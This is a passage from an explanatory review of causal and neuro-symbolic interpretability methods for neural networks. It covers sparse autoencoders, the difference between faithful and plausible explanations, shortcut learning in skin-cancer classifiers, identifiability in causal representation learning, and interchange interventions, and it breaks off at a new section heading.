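# Causal and Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Interpreting AI Models: What the Evidence Shows

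## What would count as explaining a learned model, and what do these two families of methods promise?

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Interpretability research tries to state that rule, or useful parts of it, in terms that a person can check.

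Causal methods recover the factors behind the data, or change something inside a trained network and record what happens to the output. Neuro-symbolic methods change how the model is built, joining a neural network to named concepts, logical rules or a program so that at least part of each decision passes through statements a person can read. Advocates of both promise explanations that are true of the model. Many other techniques produce explanations that sound right but may be wrong, and these are hard to distinguish from true ones.

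### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns the input, such as a photograph's pixel values, into a new list of numbers, each later layer transforms the previous list, and the last list is the output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts have directions from the strong claim that all of them do. The weak claim has decent support, but the strong one is false for some models. Single neurons are a poor substitute for directions because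 one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A network may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network whose encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list *z* with few non-zero entries, and whose decoder reconstructs an approximation *â* from that list. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ·Σ|*zᵢ*|, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. Training needs no labels; someone names each entry, or "feature", afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. The reconstruction loses information that the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with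 a tenth of the computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that many different sets of features can reach a similar value of the training formula, so a low value does not show that the features are the units the network computes with.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind for a judge who reads it alongside a risk score and mistakes it for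 the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that explains its answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. User performance and human ratings therefore can't measure faithfulness. They add that people who could judge faithfulness directly wouldn't need the explanation. They also think explanations shouldn't have to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and it is always possible to find an input where it fails. They would instead ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Measuring this remains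 an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use different proxies for faithfulness, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### A ruler in the photograph

Skin-cancer classifiers are a small example of how this goes wrong. Clinicians often measure lesions that worry them by placing an adhesive ruler alongside (*CAMEO*, 2026). Rulers are therefore correlated with malignancy, although they are not a feature of the lesion. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports a rough count from a public collection of 21,654 images, 2,282 of them malignant. Rulers or other measures appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, a photograph with a ruler shows cancer about 23% of the time, against 10.5% for the whole collection, so a network can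 lower its training error by detecting rulers. Rieger and colleagues concluded that their network did this, based on heat maps that highlighted the ruler.

Suppose an auditor runs the classifier on photographs from a clinic and finds higher malignancy scores wherever there is a ruler. The classifier may be using the ruler, but one that used only the lesion would produce the same pattern, because the rulers lie next to the lesions that look bad. Looking inside the network does not resolve this ambiguity. A common tool, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. If it detects rulers, that layer contains information about rulers, but the network may not use it.

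Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this error in a controlled experiment in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a synthetic microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then audited it on images into which they had pasted the lens, more and more often beside melanomas. The probe's importance score for the lens still rose with the correlation in the audit images, up to 12% of the total across all concepts. Their own method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts jointly, kept the lens below 1% in the last two layers. It is still a statistical method, though, and can only correct for concepts that someone has labeled.

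A correlational audit can get the direction of an effect backwards. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on simple shapes so that a feature made a label less likely, then audited the model on images where that feature was positively correlated with the label. An audit that compared only images and outputs identified the feature's true effect in 18% of 60 runs. Their own method, which used the model's activations and gradients, did so in 92%. However, they had excluded features concerning position in the image, on which their method had already failed.

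The most direct way to test whether a feature causes a classifier's errors is to change that feature in the image. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes how Nauta and colleagues trained a classifier on data where coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they inserted patches into images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses rose significantly. The lesions were unchanged, so the patches caused the additional errors.

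### Pearl's three levels

A structural causal model makes this reasoning exact by using a set of variables and an equation for each, *V* = *f*(*PA*, *U*), where *PA* stands for the variable's direct causes and *U* for outside influences that the model does not explain. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives this definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the skin clinic, the lesion's appearance *A* influences whether there is a ruler, *R* = *f*(*A*, *U*). Appearance and ruler together determine the image *X*, and the network computes its score *Y* from *X*. An intervention, written do(*R* = 1), replaces the equation for *R* with *R* = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged, so every photograph has a ruler whatever the lesion looks like. Any difference the ruler then makes to the score must come through the image and the network.

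Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to what it takes to answer them. All three apply to the classifier:

| Level | Question about the classifier | What it takes to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do photographs with rulers get higher malignancy scores? | Photographs and their scores |
| Intervention | If someone adds rulers to photographs, do the scores rise? | Edited photographs, run through the network |
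| Counterfactual | This photograph has a ruler and the network called the lesion malignant. Would it have done so without the ruler? | A model of how this photograph came about, with the ruler removed and the rest held fixed |

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the standard result that each level includes the one below it and that evidence from a lower level cannot in general settle a question at a higher one. Computing the counterfactual takes three steps: inferring from the photograph everything that produced it (the lesion, the lighting, the skin under the ruler), removing the ruler, and computing the new score. The skin under the ruler is difficult to infer because nobody has a picture of it.

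The same levels apply inside a network. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also say that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer holds the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak. A counterfactual claim would identify what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

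A network is easier to study than a clinic in one respect, because anyone with its weights can rerun the same input exactly with one activation changed. Connecting activations to concepts is still difficult. Somebody has to show that the altered activations stand for "ruler" and nothing else, and decide what to hold fixed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) handles the choice of what to hold fixed by altering the input and letting the unchanged network compute the rest. Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results described in counterfactual language. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. That count depends on which level of causal claim they assign to ordinary verbs such as "encodes", and they concede that some of the mismatch may only reflect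 the field's habits.

### What the causal family promises

The causal family offers explanations that an experiment can refute. Joshi and colleagues write that interventional evidence can distinguish a correlation that comes from a cause from one that comes from a hidden common factor, which associational evidence cannot do. One branch, causal representation learning, looks for latent variables that correspond to the causes of the data, and studies when the data and assumptions are enough to determine those variables (identifiability). Another branch tests a proposed account of how a network works by using interchange interventions, which take activations from the run on one input and insert them into the run on another. Researchers then check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

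Some researchers don't think the field needs this apparatus. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position of Nanda and colleagues, who hold that researchers should pick practical tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge a method by whether it helps. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task carries over to the real goal only if the evidence has ruled out other internal mechanisms that would succeed at the task but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, which stopped working when the data changed. Their objection seems right for safety claims, which concern untested situations. It is much weaker for exploratory work, as they acknowledge.

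### Rudin's argument and the neuro-symbolic promise

Causal work on a network's internals usually explains a model after training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place, such as a short decision tree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this alternative, for uses like bail, parole and medicine. It criticizes fitting a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and calling the imitation an explanation. If the imitation matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. Even if 90% of its explanations are right, a user cannot tell which 10% are wrong.

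An imitation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. Models that predict rearrest commonly use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so an imitation that uses race can reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook such an imitation for an explanation when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. Rudin also thinks a model can be readable without being less accurate. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

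The accuracy claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where most of Rudin's evidence lies. The record is worse for large networks, and Sharkey and colleagues found that many attempts to train interpretable activations directly had not performed competitively. The argument about imitation also overlooks narrow explanations, because it treats an explanation as a replacement for the whole model. A statement such as "adding a ruler raises the score on these photographs" can be entirely true while leaving nearly everything else about the model undescribed, and causal methods produce statements of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a different objection, that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable." Researchers had made that claim about attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weigh parts of its input, until later experiments cast doubt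 on it.

Neuro-symbolic methods extend the goal of building readable models to neural networks. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) promise explicit reasoning, "verifiable constraints on model outputs", and a way for people to instruct a system and receive explanations from it. Some of their examples can be read as rules, such as systems that learn patterns linking drugs, genes and symptoms and then apply them by symbolic inference. A related design, the concept bottleneck model, predicts named concepts and computes its answer from them.

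Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that symbols do not make a whole system transparent. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, produces proofs that a proof checker can verify line by line, but it does not explain why it tried a particular lemma. A rule can also mislead if its terms do not match what the network detects. For example, a skin classifier might have the rule "irregular border, therefore refer the patient". If its "irregular border" signal actually responds to rulers in the image, the rule sounds plausible but misdescribes the decision. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut when the answers are still correct. Evidence on such points is patchy. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation and found inconsistent evaluation and few studies with human subjects.

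### Four tests

Claims this varied need more than one kind of evidence. The cleanest comes from testing whether a method recovers a known answer. Rane and colleagues simulated images from a causal graph they designed, in which only 15 of 100 concepts influenced the network's representations, and scored each method's error from 0 (exact recovery) to 1. In the last layer before the output, their method scored 0.22 and the best of seven others scored 0.39. Such a result shows that a method can work when its designers know the answer, but simulated data may be tidier than real data, such as a hospital's.

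An explanation predicts correctly under intervention if changing something has the effect that the explanation implies. Testing this requires only the ability to make the change, not a simulated world. Janizek and colleagues compared their importance scores with the measured effects of altering features and found an overall correlation of 0.53. They found no significant positive correlation for positional features, which a single average would have hidden.

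An explanation's usefulness to people is separate from its faithfulness to the model. The system with the highlighted punctuation shows that an explanation can help its users and still be false, and a faithful account of a network may be too long for a doctor to use.

Performance in real use is the hardest to establish, because the correlations a model learned may not hold where it is used. *CAMEO* observes that shortcuts in skin-cancer classifiers appear as gaps in accuracy between skin tones, devices and clinics, but do not show up on balanced test images from the same source as the training data.

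## When can the true causes behind data be recovered?

The pixels of a skin photograph depend on far fewer factors, such as the lesion's size and darkness, the lighting, and whether a ruler lies beside the lesion. A model that worked with these factors instead of pixels would be easier to understand, and a user could test what happens when one of them changes. Causal representation learning looks for such factors in raw data when nobody has recorded their values. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) presents it as a modern form of factor analysis, a statistical technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden variables.

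Researchers in this field assume that data arise in two steps. Some process produces latent variables *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), which can influence one another along the arrows of a causal graph. An unknown "mixing function" *g* then turns them into the observation, *x* = *g*(*z*). The researcher sees many examples of *x* and trains an encoder *f*, usually a neural network, to undo the mixing and output *ẑ* = *f*(*x*). Many methods train the encoder as part of a variational autoencoder, in which a decoder learns to rebuild *x* from *ẑ* while a penalty keeps the distribution of *ẑ* close to an assumed one. Most also estimate which entries of *ẑ* cause which others.

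The latent variables cannot be recovered exactly, because the photographs contain no information about their order or units. Lesion size might come out as the third entry instead of the first, and in inches instead of millimetres. The usual target is therefore *ẑ* = *PDz*, where the matrix *P* reorders the variables and the diagonal matrix *D* rescales each one. A model is identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if every version of it that fits unlimited data perfectly has latent variables related to the true ones in this way. Some theorems guarantee only that each variable can be recovered up to an invertible function, so darkness might come out as its logarithm. Others guarantee only the recovery of blocks of variables, a notion that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines formally. Size and darkness could then be mixed with each other, but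 not with the lighting.

Finding the causal graph is a separate problem from recovering the variables. Moran and Aragam point out that the joint distribution of two dependent variables factorises both as *p*(*z*₁)*p*(*z*₂|*z*₁) and as *p*(*z*₂)*p*(*z*₁|*z*₂). Even someone who knew both variables perfectly could not determine the direction of the causal arrow from that distribution alone.

### Two Gaussian factors and a rotation

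Suppose that lesion size *z*₁ and darkness *z*₂ are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so its contour lines are circles. Now rotate the two variables by an angle θ:

*z*₁′ = *z*₁ cos θ − *z*₂ sin θ

*z*₂′ = *z*₁ sin θ + *z*₂ cos θ

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so *z*′ has the same distribution as *z*. If a decoder *g* produces the photographs from *z*, a decoder that first rotates *z*′ back and then applies *g* produces the same photographs from *z*′. The two models fit any collection of photographs equally well, whatever the angle, so collecting more does not help distinguish them.

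The angle matters for interpreting the model. At 45 degrees, *z*₂′ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 blends size and darkness, so a user who increased *z*₂′ to see the effect of a larger lesion would also make the lesion darker.

This particular ambiguity disappears if the mixing is linear and the independent factors are not Gaussian, a classical result that Moran and Aragam trace to independent component analysis. It returns when *g* can be any nonlinear function, because one can then convert each factor into a Gaussian variable with a one-variable function, rotate the Gaussian variables, and convert them back.

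Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Machine-learning researchers had spent several years trying to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with each entry tracking one factor of variation. The paper proves that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. A method that sees only *x* therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the entangled ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

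Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image collections with 50 random starting points per setting. The random starting point and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. They acknowledge, however, that the theorem concerns arbitrary data, and that real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit.

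### Information that restores identifiability

Interventions are the most powerful addition. Moran and Aragam describe a theorem by Squires and colleagues for linear mixing, *x* = *Bz*, where the latent variables follow linear causal equations. It shows that researchers can recover the latent variables, the causal graph and the mixing if they have one dataset from the undisturbed system and, for each latent variable, one dataset in which only that variable was intervened on. Each intervention must be perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from all its usual causes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) adds that one intervention per variable is also necessary in the worst case.

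A two-variable example shows why this works. Let *z*₁ = ν₁ and *z*₂ = *az*₁ + ν₂, with independent noise terms of variance 1. The inverse of their covariance matrix has rows (1 + *a*², −*a*) and (−*a*, 1). An intervention that changes the variance of *z*₁ to *s*² changes only the top-left entry, to 1/*s*² + *a*², so the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one. A perfect intervention on *z*₂ removes the arrow from *z*₁ to *z*₂ and leaves a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1/*t*², where *t*² is the new variance of *z*₂. The difference then has a nonzero determinant, −*a*²/*t*², so its rank is two. Linear mixing does not change these ranks, so an analyst who sees only *x* can tell which dataset came from an intervention on the root cause and work down the graph from there.

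Buchholz and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear mixing. As Moran and Aragam describe it, their theorem assumes that *g* is differentiable and never maps two different causes to the same observation, that the latent variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, and that each latent variable is targeted individually by a perfect intervention. Under these assumptions, a researcher can recover the graph, and each latent variable up to a one-variable function, without knowing which intervention targeted which variable. Gaussian latent variables can't be recovered from unlabelled samples alone, but they can be here because the interventions break the symmetry.

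These assumptions are hard to check. A biologist knows which gene an experiment targeted, but not whether the experiment changed one hidden process or three. The number of hidden processes is usually unknown too, so nobody can confirm that the experiments cover them all. The data can sometimes refute the assumptions. In the linear case, if none of the datasets shows a difference close to rank one, at least one assumption is false. But finding such a difference doesn't establish that the other assumptions hold.

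If interventions change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, they identify only which variables are ancestors of which, unless one also assumes that the graph is sparse. Without the assumption of linear equations, the theorems that Moran and Aragam describe require at least two perfect interventions per variable.

Other theorems replace interventions with something easier to collect:

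| Extra information | What a typical theorem assumes | What it recovers | Can anyone check the assumption? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several environments | Causal strengths and noise vary enough with a recorded context, and in one reference condition the latent variables do not influence one another | Latent variables up to permutation and rescaling | The variation in *x* is visible. The reference condition concerns hidden variables, so it needs outside knowledge |
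| Time | The experimenter knows which latent variable an intervention hit at each step | Each latent variable up to a one-variable function | Yes in a controlled experiment, rarely in a recording of an uncontrolled system |
| Paired views | Two observations of the same thing share some latent variables | The shared variables, as a block | The pairing is easy to check. Which latent variables the views share is not |
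| Sparsity | Each latent variable has "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone | Each latent variable up to a one-variable function | Partly, because anchors for the same variable vary together unusually strongly |

The entry on environments follows a theorem described in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), and the others follow Moran and Aragam. Moran and Aragam also report a result by Kivva and colleagues that needs no additional data. If the latent variables form distinct Gaussian clusters, an arbitrary rotation would change their distribution, which is enough to identify them under some conditions on *g*. But the clusters are in the hidden space, so a researcher mostly has to assume they exist.

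### Scoring a recovery

All of the common scores require the true latent variables, which is why most tests use simulated data. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a different learned one, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total correlation, and averages the results:

MCC = (1/*d*) · max over pairings π of Σ |corr(*zᵢ*, *ẑ*_π(*i*))|

An MCC of 1 means the true variables were recovered up to permutation and rescaling. The 45-degree rotation scores 0.71, since every learned variable has a correlation of ±1/√2 with each true one. A middling MCC can therefore come from a representation in which every learned variable thoroughly mixes the true ones. Another score, *R*², measures how much of the variation in the true variables a regression can predict from the learned ones. The rotated representation has an *R*² of 1 because the rotation loses no information.

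DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers compute the disentanglement score by training a predictor for each true factor and recording how much each learned variable contributes to the prediction. The score is 1 if each learned variable is important for at most one factor. Graph distance, or structural Hamming distance, counts the missing, extra or reversed arrows in the estimated causal graph, so lower is better.

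These scores are less reliable than their routine use suggests. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) constructed representations by hand, so they knew exactly how good each one was and could rule out training problems. When the true factors were strongly correlated with one another, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for an entangled representation. DCI disentanglement does not penalise omissions, so it stayed perfect for representations that had lost nine of ten factors. Both scores were also misleading when there were more learned variables than true factors, as is normal when analysing a large pretrained network. *R*² was more reliable in most of these tests, but it cannot detect a rotation.

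### From sprites to simulated traffic

Early benchmarks consisted of simple rendered shapes whose position, size and colour varied independently. Later ones added causal links. Pendulum, for example, has about 7,000 images in which the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. Causal3DIdent has 277,000 images of rendered objects with ten latent variables.

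Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a harder dataset, *CausalVerse*, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. Its 24 scenes cover people in rooms, physical experiments, robots and traffic, each with 3 to more than 100 causal variables. A simulator produced all the data, so the true variables and graphs are known, and users can change the simulation to satisfy or violate a theorem's assumptions.

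The researchers first ran existing methods without ensuring that the methods' assumptions held. On three image scenes, the best method had an average MCC of 0.58, against 0.99 for a network trained on the true values. That method, called Sufficient Change, needs at least 2*n* + 1 environments for *n* changing variables, and the data had four views. Its average *R*² was 0.91, so most of the information was present but mixed up, much as in the rotation example. Two other methods had an *R*² above 0.8 but an MCC around 0.4. Their theory guarantees only that blocks of variables can be recovered, so these scores are consistent with it. On video, none of five methods exceeded an MCC of about 0.25.

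Chen and colleagues then generated a version of one scene with enough views, and the MCC of Sufficient Change rose clearly. When they gave it wrong environment labels instead, its *R*² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. The theory therefore helps predict results in practice, but it also implies that recovery will be difficult when researchers are unsure how many latent variables there are or where one environment ends and another begins.

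### Do the published results hold up?

In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) reran the public code of CausalVAE, an influential method that learns a causal graph inside a variational autoencoder. They trained it ten times and measured how strongly its learned variables depended on the true ones, using the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships.

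| Dataset | MIC in the original paper | MIC over ten reruns | MIC in the five best reruns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Flow Noise (simulated water flow) | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

The variation between runs is at least as worrying as the lower averages. On Flow Noise, the best five runs match the published figure, but a user who trains the model once may get a much worse result. On Pendulum, even the best five runs fall short of the published figure. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed could not repeat the experiments on photographs of faces because the public code did not include them.

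They also showed that a score can depend heavily on how learned variables are matched to the true factors. An unsupervised model's four learned variables are unlabelled, so there are 24 ways to match them to the four true factors. For one model on Flow Noise, the MIC ranged from 12.95% to 67.34% depending on the match. They conclude that methods should train with labels for the true factors. This removes the ambiguity but gives up much of the original aim of finding factors that nobody had labelled. The theorems on interventions and environments show that less than full labelling can be enough.

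Their review also criticises the datasets. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is the usual source of real images in this literature. Researchers use subsets with four yes-or-no attributes and a causal graph they drew themselves. One graph has an arrow from gender to whether the eyes are open. Statistical tests also found dependence between attributes that the graphs treat as independent. Different papers trained on 20,000, 30,000 or more than 200,000 of the photographs, so their results are hard to compare.

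To simplify comparisons, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose combining a model's scores into the area of a star-shaped plot. On Pendulum this gives 0.590 for β-VAE and 0.586 for a conditional VAE, neither of which learns a causal graph, and 0.534 for CausalVAE. The normalised area equals the average of the eight scores, and CausalVAE comes last because it gets zero on two measures of how realistic its generated images look. Averaging only the five scores for reconstruction and disentanglement would put CausalVAE first, with 0.65 against 0.55 and 0.54. The ranking therefore depends on what the model is for, which the combined score doesn't show.

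One of those five, the Interventional Robustness Score, is disputed. It rewards learned variables that stay stable when other factors change, and Sadeghi and Abd Almageed recommend it. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) leaves it out for physical systems. In those systems, changing a cause must change its effect, so the score would penalise a model for learning the correct physics.

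### Real data, with and without known causes

The best real-world test so far, reported in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025), uses a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The experimenters set all five latent variables in this very simple system (the red, green and blue brightness and the two filter angles), so they knew their true values. An ordinary supervised network could reliably read these values from the camera images, so the images contained the necessary information.

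Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each from a different branch of the field, and none consistently recovered the five inputs. The method of Buchholz and colleagues, which uses interventions, had an MCC of 0.285 and a graph distance of 7.6, although five variables form only ten pairs. When Gamella and colleagues replaced the real images with ones from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel, the MCC rose to 0.891 and the graph distance fell to 2.0. They attribute the difference to noise in the light source and camera, since the method assumes the mixing is deterministic. All cameras have some noise, so this assumption will fail in most laboratories.

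The method based on paired views recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even when one view was an almost direct reading of an angle. A third method, CITRIS, uses sequences with known interventions. Its learned variables explained only 9% of the variation in the inputs they should have matched, and 12% on simulated data. Noise cannot be the main explanation in these two cases. Gamella and colleagues suspect some combination of wrong assumptions and training difficulties, but could not rule out the choice of network or the amount of data as causes.

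The experiment tested only three methods, and the researchers favoured those with usable code. They also set the causal relationships among the inputs themselves, so the experiment tested assumptions about mixing, not whether natural causes follow the assumed equations. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than a cell or a hospital, so a general-purpose method should work there. Success would have been weaker evidence than failure, as the researchers say, because it would not guarantee success elsewhere.

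Some biological data look better suited to the theorems. In Perturb-Seq experiments, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch genes on or off, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Targeting a gene is an intervention, and the latent variables might be "gene programs", groups of genes that act together. Moran and Aragam describe how Zhang and colleagues applied a causal autoencoder to data in which each intervention activated a single gene. The model assigned each targeted gene to one latent variable, and the researchers interpreted each latent variable by looking at the genes assigned to it.

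Nobody has a list of the true gene programs to compare with a model's result. A sensible-looking group of genes is a reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't show that the model found the causes. Accurate predictions for interventions the model has not seen would be stronger evidence, although several different sets of latent variables might lead to the same predictions. The usual compromise is to test the method on other data whose true factors are known. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) presents a method for cells but tests whether it recovers true factors on Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects.

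The same division appears in recent work on time series. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports an MCC of about 0.95 on synthetic data, where an older method, iVAE, reached between 0.23 and 0.37. On real data, the paper measures how useful the learned variables are for forecasting. Good forecasts are useful, but they don't show that the learned variables are the true causes, because a rotated representation contains the same information and could forecast equally well.

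### Causes of the data and reasons for a decision

Even perfect recovery of the causes behind the data would not explain how the skin-cancer classifier works. Suppose a method had extracted lesion size, darkness and the presence of a ruler from the clinic's photographs. The classifier is a different function of the same photographs, and it might use all three variables, only the ruler, or some property of the image file that the method discarded as noise. An auditor would have precise variables to change, but would still need to experiment on the classifier to explain it.

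Moran and Aragam share Rudin's preference for models that are interpretable from the start. A classifier could compute its decisions from the recovered variables, provided that the encoder has found the right ones and that people can understand them. Identifiability does not guarantee that people can. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, produces well-defined factors that often have no clear meaning. Similarly, a theorem that variables can be recovered up to permutation and rescaling does not establish which one represents a ruler. Neuro-symbolic models start with named concepts, but their rules may still allow more than one meaning for each name.

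Researchers who study a trained network also face a version of the rotation problem, because they have to decide which directions in its activations count as variables. They can change any activation, which gives them an advantage over the biologist with a dish of cells, but the results of even unlimited interventions may fit more than one account of the network's algorithm.

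## How can experiments on a network's internals show which algorithm it runs?

A network that adds two-digit numbers correctly might carry the one, as children learn to do at school, or it might have memorised a table of answers. Ordinary sums cannot distinguish these possibilities, because both methods give the same answers. Researchers can try to distinguish them by changing the network's activations partway through a sum. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a true description of a more complicated system. The procedure has four steps:

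1. Write down a small causal model that solves the task, with named variables between the input and the output.
2. Pair each of those variables with a part of the network.
3. Choose two inputs, a "base" and a "source". Run the causal model on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. Run the network on the base too, but give the paired part the activations it has on the source.
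4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The swap in step 3 is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB* that swaps are appealing because they only give a part of the network values it actually takes on some input, whereas adding noise or inserting a constant may give it values it never takes.

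### Swapping the carry between two sums

Let the two numbers have tens digits *a*₁ and *b*₁ and ones digits *a*₀ and *b*₀. School addition is then a causal model with three intermediate variables:

carry *C* = 1 if *a*₀ + *b*₀ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

ones digit *U* = the last digit of *a*₀ + *b*₀

tens *T* = *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *C*

The answer is 10*T* + *U*. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, and swap only the carry:

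| | Base, 17 + 25 | Source, 30 + 47 | Base with the source's carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones digit | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Tens | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

The causal model now outputs 32 instead of 42. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher picks a location that might hold the carry, such as part of one layer's activations at the equals sign, copies those activations from the run on 30 + 47, and pastes them into the run on 17 + 25. An output of 32 would be good evidence that the location holds the carry, because 32 is the wrong answer to both sums and the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. If the network still outputs 42, the carry is either somewhere else or stored in more than one place. An output of 77 suggests that the location holds the whole answer, and an output of 37 suggests that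 it holds the ones digit as well as the carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/*n*) · Σ **1**[ *N*(*b*; *H* ← *H*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*; *C* ← *C*(*s*)) ]

The sum runs over *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. *N* is the network, and *H* is the chosen part of it. *A* is the causal model, and *C* is its variable. **1**[…] equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. There are 8,100 addition problems with two two-digit numbers, which make about 65.6 million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample.

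An IIA means little without a baseline. If the ones digits are random, the carry is 1 in 45% of sums, so the base and the source have the same carry in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of pairs. The swap should not change the answer in those pairs. In a network that adds perfectly, a location with no influence on the answer would therefore score about 0.5.

Small networks trained on arithmetic seem to use a carry. According to *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a swap that changed only the deciding carry flipped exactly the answer digit that depended on it, and control swaps did not. But no single component was necessary, because the networks passed the carry along by more than one route. A researcher who disabled one route and saw no change could have wrongly concluded that the route had no role.

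### Variables spread over several neurons

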